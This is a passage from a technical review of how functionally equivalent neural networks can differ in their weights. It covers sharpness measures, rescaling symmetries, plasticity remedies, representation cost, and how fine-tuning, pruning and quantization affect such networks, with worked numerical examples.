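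*Continual backpropagation*, the method of Dohare and colleagues, works similarly but runs continuously. It ranks units by their activity multiplied by the total size of their outgoing weights, and resets the lowest-ranked. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-100 network, it replaced about one of the 512 units every 200 updates. New units start with outgoing weights of zero, which would put them at the bottom of the ranking, so they are protected from replacement for a set period. The method eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. Removing a little-used unit changes the outputs slightly, so this method too only approximately preserves the function the network computes.

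### Remedies that also change the function

Ash and Adams proposed *shrink and perturb*, which multiplies every weight by a factor λ below 1 and adds a little noise:

θ ← λθ + noise

This closed the gap between warm-started and new networks in their experiments, and the warm-started networks still trained faster than new ones. In a ReLU network without biases or normalization, shrinking alone changes the predicted probabilities but not which class scores highest. For example, in a three-layer network, λ = 0.5 divides every logit by eight. With two classes, if the correct class's logit was 8 higher than the other's, it is now 1 higher, and the correct class's probability falls from 99.97% to 73%.

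The magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to that logit grows from about 0.0003 to 0.27. A network can therefore learn differently after shrinking because it is less confident, even if nothing is wrong with how its weights encode the function. The noise changes the outputs further. If a network learns better after shrink and perturb, we can tell that the procedure works, but not which of these changes was responsible. The same is true of weight decay during training and of penalties that pull the weights back toward their initial values.

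The harm from a larger change to the function can also outweigh any gain in plasticity. Nikishin and colleagues tried shrink and perturb and partial resets on the 57 Atari games, and neither did significantly better than the untreated agent. The mildest settings they tried, with no shrinking, worked best, perhaps because the agent had stored too little past experience to relearn what it lost. In *FIRE* (2026), language models that had pretrained for longer on one dataset did worse when pretraining continued on a second, but resetting all their weights made the results even worse.

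## Can the hidden differences be measured?

Before fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights, an engineer would like to know how it will respond. A measure that predicts this must give different values for networks that compute the same function but respond differently, and the same value for networks that respond alike, such as a network and a copy with its hidden units reordered. No single measure can do this for every kind of change, because rescaling, for example, alters a network's response to noise of a fixed size but not to noise proportional to each weight.

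### How rescaling sharpens a minimum

Sharpness is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Researchers usually compute it from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The sum of its diagonal entries gives the average rise under random noise, and its largest eigenvalue gives the rise in the steepest direction.

Many researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima generalize better. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that this can't be true as stated. Rescaling a ReLU layer by a factor α changes the Hessian H to

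H′ = DHD

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each incoming weight and α for each outgoing one. If an incoming weight has curvature γ, its curvature becomes γ/α², which exceeds any limit if α is small enough. Every minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has exact equivalents that are as sharp as we like. If one network generalizes better than another, some equivalent of the better network is also the sharper of the two.

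For f(x) = abx with the loss ½(ab − 4)², the only nonzero eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at a perfect fit is a² + b². It is 8 at (a, b) = (2, 2), 64.25 at (8, 0.5) and about 1,600 at (40, 0.1).

Other definitions have similar problems. One uses the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Moving 0.1 away from (2, 2) raises the loss by at most about 0.04, but moving 0.1 away from (0.1, 40) can set the first weight to zero, which removes the slope and raises the loss by 8. Another uses the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. In the example, the strip where ab lies between 3.9 and 4.1 extends without end and has infinite area.

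However, rescaling can't make a minimum arbitrarily flat. The sum a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|, which is 8 here. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives similar lower bounds for deeper linear networks. For a given architecture, the lowest sharpness at which a network can express a function is a function-based measure, like the representation cost. Only the sharpness above this lowest value, 56.25 at (8, 0.5), comes from how the weights encode the function.

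### Measures that ignore rescaling

*Adaptive sharpness*, which Jungmin Kwon and co-workers introduced in 2021, disturbs each weight in proportion to its size. For small disturbances of relative size ρ, the average rise in loss is about

(ρ²/2)·Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

Rescaling multiplies wᵢ² and divides Hᵢᵢ by the same factor, so the sum doesn't change. In the two-weight example, it gives 16ρ² for every pair with ab = 4.

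Adaptive sharpness disturbs each weight in proportion to its size, which removes the dependence on rescaling but makes the measure depend on the choice of axes. Suppose an attention head computes the score q₁k₁ + q₂k₂, the target is 4, and the loss is half the squared error. The score is correct when the query and key weights are both (2, 0), and it stays correct when both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 1.41). Ordinary sharpness is 8 in both cases, but adaptive sharpness falls from 16ρ² to 8ρ² after the rotation.

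In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) suspected that this was why adaptive sharpness had predicted generalization poorly in transformers. Their measure, *geodesic sharpness*, treats all the equivalent networks produced by a chosen set of symmetries as a single point. It ignores movement between them and disturbs the network along geodesics, the straightest paths in the resulting geometry. Approximating these paths to first order gives adaptive sharpness again. When they included higher-order terms, they found strong correlations between geodesic sharpness and generalization in large vision and language transformers.

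Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proved a link between this kind of flatness and SGD. Take a network that fits its training data perfectly, and suppose that one SGD step doesn't, on average, enlarge small displacements from that solution. The sum of second derivatives, computed in a geometry with the symmetries removed, is then at most

2B/η

where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. Under further assumptions, this limits how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the input. Miyagawa checked the bound on a ReLU network with ten hidden units, using 27 combinations of batch size and learning rate. It held for all 11 combinations that met the stability condition.

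The theorem's version of SGD also uses gradients from this geometry, so equivalent networks take equivalent steps by construction. Ordinary SGD updates (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) differently, and the bound does not describe that difference.

### What sharpness has predicted

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of adaptive sharpness described here. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, they compared adaptive sharpness with test error in several groups of models, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the sharper model of every pair has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error.

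| Models | Differences in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and others | Correlation near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, number of epochs and others | Sharpness didn't identify the best models, and flatter ones did worse on unusual images |
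| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | Correlation at most 0.04 |

The BERT copies are the best controlled of these. They started from the same pretrained weights, trained on the same examples and had very similar test scores. But their error rates on one set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness didn't predict which copies would fail.

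Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, keeping only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets that used the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another.

A simple model suggests why no version of sharpness works everywhere. In a linear function where each slope is the product of two weights, and with a suitable scaling, average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute slopes, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute slope. For networks with slopes of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2), the sums are 3 and 6, but the largest slopes are 3 and 2, so the first network is flatter by the average measure and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The sum is the better guide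 to test loss when only a few inputs matter, but even then the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.8 in 200 trained networks.

These studies tested whether sharpness predicts generalization, which depends only on the function, so a measure for that purpose should ignore rescaling. But a measure of how a network responds to change often has to take rescaling into account, because otherwise it can't predict the differences that rescaling causes. For example, adaptive sharpness would be identical for the original and equalized versions of MobileNetV2, although rounding ruined only the original.

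Ordinary sharpness can be measured. In studies described earlier, flatter networks tended to do better after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71 between sharpness and performance. They also tended to do better on a second task when pretraining loss was matched, and after rounding.

The learning rate may confound the fine-tuning and rounding results. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that networks trained at higher rates tended to have lower adaptive sharpness, whether or not they generalized better. Sharpness may therefore predict fine-tuning or rounding damage partly because it reflects the learning rate. An experimenter could separate the effects of sharpness and learning rate by rescaling one trained network by different amounts and fine-tuning each version. Rescaling would change the network's ordinary sharpness without changing its function or training history.

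### Counting flat directions

The *local learning coefficient* measures how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted rise in loss gets smaller. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines it as the exponent λ in

V(c) ~ c^λ

where V(c) is the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss is at most c above its value there. If the loss is w², the region runs from −√c to √c, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, λ is ¼. A direction in which the loss doesn't rise at all contributes nothing. When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate directions, their contributions add up.

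A smooth, reversible change of weights can stretch the region, but when c is small it only multiplies the volume by a roughly constant factor. The exponent stays the same, so λ is ½ at both (2, 2) and (8, 0.5).

Reducible networks can have different exponents even when they compute the same function. The table shows two networks that both compute 8·tanh(2x). Each has two units and no biases, so it has four weights. The loss is the mean squared error over many inputs.

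| Network | Directions where the loss rises as a square | As a fourth power | Not at all | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8·tanh(2x) + 0·tanh(3x) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3·tanh(2x) + 5·tanh(2x) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

In the first network, the ignored unit's incoming weight can change without changing the output, but its outgoing weight can't. In the second, outgoing weight can shift between the duplicates without changing the output. Moving their incoming weights apart while keeping the weighted average fixed changes the output only to second order, so the loss rises only as the fourth power of the separation. No smooth, reversible map between the weights near one setting and those near the other can preserve the function, because it would also preserve λ, which differs between the two.

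The coefficient would still miss large differences in response. Changing the outgoing weights from 3 and 5 to 1000 and −992 leaves λ at 1.25, although the network then responds far more strongly to SGD and noise.

Researchers can't measure the volume as c goes to zero in a large network. Instead, they take many noisy gradient steps around the trained weights, use an extra term to pull the weights back toward the start, and convert the average rise in loss into an estimate of λ. This pull depends on ordinary distance, so it can make the estimate change under rescaling. In a quadratic approximation, a direction of curvature h contributes

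½ · h/(h + g)

instead of ½, where g is the strength of the pull relative to that of the loss. With g = 8, the estimate is 0.25 at (2, 2) and 0.44 at (8, 0.5). With g = 0.08, both are close to 0.5.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) tested an estimator of this coefficient on 299 deep linear networks, for which theory gives the true value. Each estimate took 10,000 to 50,000 sampling steps, and the right step size varied between networks and even between regions of one network's weight space. It is also less certain how well the theory applies to ordinary networks. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that the theory's predictions apply directly only at the global minimum of the loss.

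### The tangent kernel and the Hessian's spectrum

The tangent kernel contains more information than sharpness about how a network will train. With squared error and a perfect fit, the nonzero eigenvalues of the loss Hessian equal those of the kernel, apart from a factor that depends on the number of examples. Sharpness reduces these eigenvalues to a single number, whereas the kernel also contains information about how training on one input changes the output for another.

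Take the earlier networks A and B, which differ only in storing the first of their two slopes as (2, 2) or (8, 0.5). For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), their kernels are

[8, 0; 0, 8] and [64.25, 0; 0, 8]

These matrices correctly predict that network B will learn its first slope about eight times as fast as its second. The prediction holds for small SGD steps but not for Adam. The full kernel also takes a lot of computation. For 10,000 images and 1,000 classes, it would have 10 million rows and 10 million columns, so researchers usually work with a sample or a summary.

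One such summary is the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Researchers call a model *sloppy* if a few combinations of weights strongly affect its output and the rest hardly matter. In *Functional Equivalence and Geometric Diversity in Neural Network Approximations*, Anuragine and Jagadeesan (2026) trained networks to approximate elementary mathematical functions, with and without noise. They found large groups of networks with practically indistinguishable outputs but diverse geometry. All had redundant structure and a low *effective rank*, an estimate of how many independent directions matter. They propose a criterion for choosing among such networks based on simplicity, ease of estimation and the computation needed to run them.

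This supports the idea that networks with closely matching outputs often have measurably different weights, but it doesn't show that the differences predict how the networks respond to change. Rescaling alone could produce some of these differences. Effective rank, defined as the exponential of the entropy of the normalized eigenvalues, is 2 for network A and about 1.4 for network B, although the two networks compute exactly the same function. An experimenter could balance the weights before measuring to see how much diversity remains. A low effective rank may also come from the task. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that deep networks are sloppy because their tasks are intrinsically low-dimensional.

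### Comparing hidden activities

Representation similarity measures compare two networks' hidden activities on the same inputs. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, describe three common ones:

- Singular vector canonical correlation analysis aligns the main directions of variation in two layers.
- Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between inputs in one layer with the corresponding distances in another.
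- Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares inner products between inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1.

Reordering the hidden units, rotating the layer's activities, or multiplying all the activities by the same factor doesn't change CKA, but rescaling individual units does. Suppose two units have the activities (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) on four inputs. If we multiply the first unit's activity by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the function stays the same, but the CKA between the two versions is only 0.71.

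CKA can also miss differences that affect how networks respond to change. The networks (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) have hidden activities of 2x and 8x, which differ only in scale, so their CKA is 1, yet they respond very differently to SGD and noise. A CKA score, whether low or high, is therefore poor evidence of whether two networks will respond alike.

The term "functional similarity" can be confusing. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) uses it to include internal representations, whereas Jankowski and colleagues reserve it for outputs. CKA compares hidden activities, which can differ between exactly equivalent networks, so it isn't a function-based measure.

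### Straight lines between networks

Another test averages two networks' weights in varying proportions:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss along this line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends. Two networks with no barrier between them are *linearly connected*.

Networks that compute exactly the same function can have a high barrier between them. The weight pairs (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) both give a slope of 4, but their midpoint, (5, 1.25), gives a slope of 6.25. Reordering units can also create a barrier, even though the reordered copy trains identically. The network 3·ReLU(2x + 1) + 5·ReLU(x − 4) outputs 9 at x = 1, and so does a copy with its two units swapped. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives 8·ReLU(1.5x − 1.5), which outputs 0 at x = 1.

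Experimenters can reduce such barriers by matching up the units before they average the weights. Undoing any rescaling as well removes the barrier between (2, 2) and (8, 0.5), but it also removes the difference that makes these networks respond differently. Two networks with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a bent path without one, like the paths that Farrugia-Roberts found between equivalent reducible networks.

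The loss barrier between two networks predicts whether averaging their weights will produce a working network, because the average lies on the straight line between them, where the barrier is measured. Someone who only wants to check whether two transformers are equivalent could use the quantities proposed in *Curvature Meets Bispectrum*, which the symmetries of attention don't change.

### Disturbing the weights directly

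The simplest way to find out how a network responds to small changes is to use a *perturbation probe*, which prunes a few weights, adds noise or flips some signs, and then measures the outputs again without retraining.

Jankowski and colleagues used such probes on ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. Some had learned an easy task, distinguishing images of 0 from 7, and others a harder one, distinguishing 7 from 9. Both kinds had high test accuracy. The harder-task networks tolerated less noise and lost accuracy faster as pruning removed their smallest weights. Replacing every weight by its sign, +1 or −1, reduced their accuracy to chance but did little harm to the easy-task networks. The spread of the weights wasn't a consistent sign of which task a network had learned, since it was smaller for the easy task than for the harder one with digits, but larger with pictures of clothing.

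Removing small weights before replacing the rest with their signs restored much of the accuracy. Suppose a unit has one weight of 3 and ten weights of ±0.1. The large weight normally dominates, but replacing every weight with its sign gives them all size 1, so the ten small ones together can outweigh it. Adding moderate noise before taking the signs, or flipping the signs of some small weights, also improved accuracy.

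The networks in this experiment computed different functions, so the results can't isolate the effect of the encoding. The probes also differ in what they can detect. Positive rescaling never changes a weight's sign, so rescaled copies of a network without biases become identical when every weight is replaced by its sign. But magnitude pruning and noise of a fixed size affect the copies differently.

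A probe best predicts the effect of a later change when the two are similar. Jankowski and colleagues applied their probe layer by layer to DistilBERT, a small language model they used to find names in text. Keeping only the signs of the weights in its deeper layers did not reduce accuracy, which directly indicates how far those layers can be compressed.

A model's response to random noise is a less certain guide to its response to other changes. In Springer and colleagues' overtrained models, damage from noise and damage from fine-tuning rose together, but noise didn't reproduce the shifts in safety behavior that Kaya found after rounding. Noise may therefore help predict how much performance a model will lose, but not which behaviors will change.

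In the table, "rotation" means rotating the residual stream or the space shared by queries and keys.

| Measure | Function-preserving changes that don't affect it | Cost | Demonstrated predictive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sharpness | Permutation, rotation | Repeated gradient computations | Correlates with results after fine-tuning, but the learning rate may explain part of this |
| Adaptive sharpness | Permutation, rescaling | About 20 gradient steps for the worst-case version | Test error in some groups of similar image networks |
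| Geodesic sharpness | The symmetries included in its geometry | Gradients along approximate geodesics | Generalization in transformers |
| Local learning coefficient | Smooth, reversible changes, for the ideal value only | Thousands of sampling steps | No response to later changes in the studies above |
| Tangent kernel | Permutation, rotation | One gradient per output and input | Effect of a small SGD step, by derivation |
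| CKA | Permutation, rotation, scaling a whole layer | Running both networks on the same inputs | No response to later changes in the studies above |
| Loss barrier | None, unless the units are matched first | One evaluation per point on the line | Whether averaging the weights works |
| Noise of a fixed size | Permutation, rotation (on average) | One evaluation per random disturbance | Rises with fine-tuning damage in models pretrained for longer |
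| Keeping only the signs | Permutation, rescaling (without biases) | One evaluation | Which layers tolerate this form of compression |

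## Is the response a property of the function or of the weights?

By definition, two networks that compute exactly the same function have the same value of every measure that depends only on that function, so no such measure can explain why they respond differently to fine-tuning, pruning or noise.

How much trained networks differ in their response for reasons other than their functions is an open question that the definitions don't settle. An experimenter can rescale a network until its response is as extreme as they like, but ordinary training doesn't choose weights that way.

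### Three positions

On the *parametric view*, the response belongs to the weights. Every later change acts on the weights, so for a given optimizer and new data, they determine the result. The function is related to the response only because the same weights determine both. Thomas (2025) makes a general argument of this kind in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*: different internal mechanisms can produce the same results in everything we observe from outside, which hides errors that would appear if someone edited the mechanisms. Thomas offers a formal framework and leaves experiments to later work.

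On the *functional view*, training removes most of the freedom to encode the same function in different ways. Weight decay and gradient noise push networks toward balanced weights of nearly the smallest possible size, so networks that learn the same function end up with similar encodings, and the function largely determines the response. MobileNetV2 is harder for supporters to dismiss than a network rescaled by a factor of a million, which they can say training would never produce. Ordinary training produced the version of MobileNetV2 that rounding ruined, and researchers had to construct the robust one.

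On the *relational view*, a response is a property of the function, weights, architecture, optimizer and kind of change together. Calling a network fragile makes no sense without specifying the kind of change, because one network can be more fragile than another under one kind and less fragile under a different kind.

### Representation cost and excess

To test the functional view, we need to know how much of a network's weight norm its function requires. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, defines the representation cost of a function f as the smallest sum of squared weights among all the networks of a given depth that compute it:

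R(f) = min ‖W‖², over all W with f_W = f

The sum of squares of any network then splits into two parts:

‖W‖² = R(f) + excess

Exactly equivalent networks of the same depth share R(f), so they can differ only in their excess.

For f(x) = abx with a slope of 4, R(f) is 8. The weights (a, b) = (8, 0.5) have a sum of squares of 64.25, so their excess is 56.25. The network's response to a small gradient step splits the same way, because a² + b² is also the tangent kernel at x = 1.

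Weight decay connects this cost to training. If C is any cost that depends only on the function, then

min over W of [C(f_W) + λ‖W‖²] = min over f of [C(f) + λR(f)]

The best weights on the left always have zero excess, because otherwise other weights would compute the same function with a smaller penalty. Jacot notes that representation cost also describes the bias of networks trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

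This identity concerns the best possible weights, which training may approach slowly. With the step size and decay strength both at 0.01, as in the earlier weight decay example, the excess at (8, 0.5) takes about 11,500 steps to fall from 56.25 to 2.2. A long pretraining run might remove the excess, but a short fine-tuning run would not.

Networks that compute the same function can respond differently to some changes even when they have zero excess. For example, two networks can both compute 4·ReLU(x) with two hidden units and no biases. In the first, one unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 2, and the other has weights of 0. In the second, all four weights are √2. The sum of squares is 8 in both networks, which is the minimum, and a small SGD step has the same effect on both. But removing one of the smallest weights leaves the first network with a slope of 4 and the second with a slope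 of 2. Rotations also preserve the sum of squares, so networks with zero excess can respond differently to Adam and rounding too.

### Does training remove the excess?

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) give the functional view some of its best theoretical support in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They studied how SGD changes the quantities that gradient flow conserves, such as the imbalance between a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Gradient noise moves these quantities at a rate proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

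They proved that, unless the noise vanishes, each continuous family of equivalent networks produced by such a symmetry contains exactly one point where the effects of noise and weight decay balance, and that SGD tends to move toward this point from either side. The starting weights then no longer affect where in the family SGD ends up. In a matrix factorization test that started SGD and gradient descent from the same weights, SGD reached the predicted solution and gradient descent ended an order of magnitude away from it.

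With a small learning rate or a large batch, the drift is slow and becomes noticeable only after the loss has nearly stopped falling. It stops if a network fits every training example perfectly, but Ziyin and colleagues consider this irrelevant to large language models, which are trained on far more text than they could fit. Their proof covers SGD, but most language models are trained with Adam.

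The point where SGD settles need not have small weights, because the noise balances gradients rather than weights. Consider a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and K outputs, whose errors fluctuate independently and by the same amount. Without weight decay, the noise balances when the squared outgoing weights add up to K times the squared incoming weight. The sum of squares is then

½(√K + 1/√K) · R(f)

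With one output this equals R(f), but with 100 outputs it is about five times as large. SGD would still reach this point from any initialization. The functional view can therefore hold without its claim that training finds nearly minimal weights, as long as the function, the data and the optimizer together determine the encoding, though accepting that condition already concedes something to the relational view.

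### Functions that force sharp minima

Some functions have no flat encoding in a network's weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved this for functions that depend on many parts of the input. They measured this dependence by *average sensitivity*, which for a yes-or-no function of n bits is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs.

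| Function of n bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of ones even? | n |
| Majority: are more than half of the bits ones? | About √n |
| First bit: is the first bit a one? | 1 |

Now move the weights a tiny distance in a random direction and measure the average squared change in the output. For a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of +1 and −1, this change is at least about

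average sensitivity / n

in the limit of very long inputs. The limit is 1 for parity, which is the error of a network that always outputs zero. It is 0 for the other two functions, so the theorem doesn't require their minima to be sharp.

Parity is fragile because attention averages over the input, and flipping one of n bits changes the average by only about 1/n. To turn that small change into a different answer, the transformer needs either large weights or a normalization layer that divides by a very small number. Either one also magnifies the effect of any disturbance of the weights.

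Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, using ten random initializations for each function and input length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for transformers trained to compute parity. It was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly rose, for those trained to compute the majority bit, the first bit or the average of the bits.

Another of their experiments separated the effect of the function from that of any particular set of weights. They trained a transformer on part of a random function of ten bits and used it to label all 1,024 possible inputs. The resulting function was less sensitive than the original. They then trained new transformers on each complete function, and those that learned the less sensitive one had flatter minima. Because these networks were trained from scratch, the difference in sharpness came from the functions they learned. *Language Models,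 Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a related finding by Vasudeva and colleagues, who extended sensitivity beyond yes-or-no functions and found that lower sensitivity accompanied flatter minima and better robustness.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on sharpness, so a transformer that computes an insensitive function can still have a sharp minimum. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on the parity of 25 bits, sharpness rose steeply as the loss fell to zero, then declined with further training to a level well above zero. The networks computed almost the same function throughout that decline, so much of the peak sharpness must have come from how the weights encoded the function. The remaining sharpness may be closer to what the function requires.

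Sharpness also depends on how a transformer computes parity. If it writes down the running parity after each bit, each step depends on only a few inputs. With this method, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. The lower bound therefore depends on the architecture and the number of computation steps as well as the function. Hahn and Rofin proved it only for transformers that read the whole input at once and give a single output, which excludes most current language models.

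### Can the function predict transfer?

If the function largely determines the response, a measure that depends only on the function should predict how well a network learns new tasks. One candidate is *geometric complexity*, the average squared size of the gradient of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For f(x) = 4x it is 16, whatever weights the network uses to compute the function.

*The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2024) reports that image networks with lower geometric complexity after pretraining did better on new classes, given five examples of each. But the researchers measured complexity at the last hidden layer instead of the outputs. Multiplying that layer's activations by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes this measure 100 times as large. Their theoretical bound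 corrects for this by dividing the measure by the squared distances between classes in the hidden layer, but rescaling individual units can still change the ratio. In these transfer tests, they also controlled complexity through the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, any of which could affect transfer in other ways. The result shows that a property of the hidden layer can help predict transfer, but not that the function alone is enough to predict it.

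The function does determine much about the final hidden layer, however. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known theorem about models that, like language models, compute each logit as the inner product of a final hidden vector and a vector for the possible answer. If two such models give identical probabilities on every input, and their final vectors have the same number of dimensions and use all of them, an invertible linear map turns one model's final hidden layer into the other's. Linear probes can therefore recover the same information from that layer in both models, even if the architectures differ.

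An invertible map can still stretch some directions a million times more than others, so gradient descent may learn from one of these layers far more slowly. And the theorem requires identical probabilities, whereas Nielsen and colleagues showed that nearly identical ones can come from very different hidden layers. Their guarantee depends on τ, the smallest probability either model gives to any answer:

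(logit distance)² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) · divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure used earlier to compare the Korean students. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00001, so the multiplier is at least 53 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of 53,000, so the bound barely limits how far apart the logits can be.

Nielsen and colleagues trained image models to imitate a teacher. Students that matched its probabilities lost much of the information a linear probe could read from the teacher, while students that matched its logits preserved more. Researchers who claim to hold the function fixed should therefore compare logits, including those of unlikely answers.

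### When the kind of change decides

Two networks from the discussion of relearning show how a ranking can reverse. Both have the form f(x₁, x₂) = c(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) with c = 0, so they output zero on every input. Network S has w = (0, 1) and network N has w = (1, 0.1). We train one copy of each network to output 1 on the input (0, 1) and another copy to output 1 on (1, 0), using a single step of size 0.5 each time.

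| | Network S | Network N |
|---|---|---|
| Representation cost | 0 | 0 |
| Excess | 1 | 1.01 |
| Output on (0, 1) after training on it | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Output on (1, 0) after training on it | 0 | 0.5 |

Network S learns the first example much faster than the other network, but it receives no gradient on the second and can never learn it. Neither the function, which is the same for both networks, nor the excess, which is nearly the same, predicts these results. Which network is more ready to learn therefore depends on the task.

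Lehman and Stanley found a similar dependence in experiments on forgetting. They repeatedly fine-tuned networks on one part of the input, toward a new target and then back to the original, and then measured the error on the rest of the input. In the simplest task, the networks computed |x|, and fine-tuning on x ≥ 0 alone moved the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. A hand-built network that shared one representation between both sides forgot less than networks trained by gradient descent. The evolved picture networks likewise forgot less than their trained copies when the new target was, for example, a skull with an open mouth.

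The advantage depended on the change:

- When the new target for |x| was a sawtooth wave, which doesn't fit the hand-built network's symmetry, that network no longer forgot less than the trained ones.
- When someone painted an X on one side of the skull, both the evolved network and its trained copy forgot heavily.
- When the slope jumped straight to 0.25, even the hand-built network forgot. With at least five intermediate targets it largely avoided this, but the trained networks didn't benefit from them.
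- When the new target was a scaled version of the whole output, which any network can reach by scaling its last layer, the trained networks forgot much less.

At most, these networks were equivalent on the tested inputs. Lehman and Stanley got a closer match by adding spare units to the evolved networks, with outgoing weights so near zero that the picture stayed the same. In every picture task, the more spare units they added, the more the network forgot. This is good evidence that the encoding affects forgetting even when the function barely differs, although adding units also makes the network larger.

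Lehman and Stanley attribute low forgetting to a unified representation, but a network with completely separate parts would also pass their test. In k₁·ReLU(x) + k₂·ReLU(−x), the second unit is inactive whenever x is positive, so fine-tuning on positive inputs can't change k₂, and the network would forget nothing about the negative side. The harm to the trained networks must therefore come from weights that affect both sides without keeping them consistent.

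### An experiment to separate the views

The three views predict different results for an experiment that none of the studies described here carried out in full. The experimenter would start with perhaps 20 networks that share an architecture and training data but have different random seeds, and rescale the units of each to make several copies that compute exactly the same function. They would then repeat the same fine-tuning on every copy with the examples in several different orders, to measure the effect of chance.

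The relevant comparison is between the variance in response among copies of one network and the variance among the averages for networks trained from different seeds. Suppose the copies of one network lose 4, 5 and 6 points of accuracy on their old task, and those of another lose 14, 15 and 16. The choice of copy then matters much less than the seed. If the copies of both networks lose anywhere from 4 to 16 points, the choice of copy matters more than the seed.

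Large rescaling factors could produce almost any variance among copies, so the experimenter should first measure how much the ratio of incoming to outgoing weights varies in ordinary trained networks and keep the factors within that range. The experimenter could check the procedure with reordered copies, which should respond identically even though, as *Model Merging* (2026) points out, their weights can lie far apart.

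A large variance between seeds would be ambiguous, because different seeds usually produce different functions as well as different encodings. An experimenter could reduce the ambiguity by training new networks from several random initializations to match the logits of a single network on a wide range of inputs. Any large differences in how these new networks respond to change would come mostly from their encodings.

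If the functional view is right, both the imitators and the moderately rescaled copies should respond almost alike. If they respond very differently, the experimenter could repeat the test with another optimizer, with pruning and with rounding. If the simplest form of the parametric view is right, the same networks should be fragile in every test. If their ranking by fragility changes from test to test, the relational view describes them better.

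### Two meanings of "simple"

People often say that training tends to find simple solutions. This can mean that it finds weights that are simple in some sense, such as small or at a flat minimum, or that it finds a simple function. Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the other.

Representation cost, R(f), connects the function to the weights. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) calls it "the actual inductive bias of learning", because keeping the weights small amounts to searching for a function with a low representation cost. R(f) can never exceed a network's sum of squared weights, so small weights guarantee a low representation cost, but the converse doesn't hold. Networks S and N both compute zero, the function with the lowest representation cost, yet S still holds a feature that lets it regain its missing skill in three steps.

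Hahn and Rofin's lower bound has the same asymmetry, so showing that a transformer has learned an insensitive function doesn't prove that it will tolerate noise or rounding in its weights.

Which function counts as simple also depends on the architecture. For a fully connected linear network with L layers, Jacot gives the representation cost as

R = L·Σ sᵢ^(2/L)

where the numbers sᵢ are the factors by which the function stretches its input along perpendicular directions. The table compares two functions that each have two such directions.

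| Stretching factors | Cost with two layers | Cost with four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 and 0 | 18 | 12 |

With two layers, the first function is simpler. With four layers, the second is, because greater depth favors functions that use fewer directions.

A preference for simple functions can also lead to the wrong answer. Jacot proved that in very deep ReLU networks with weight decay, the best weights give a function that is close to rank one, meaning it depends on roughly one internal dimension. Such a function can fit any finite training set, even when the true function needs more dimensions. With more training data, the network has to be deeper before the best weights give a function this simple.

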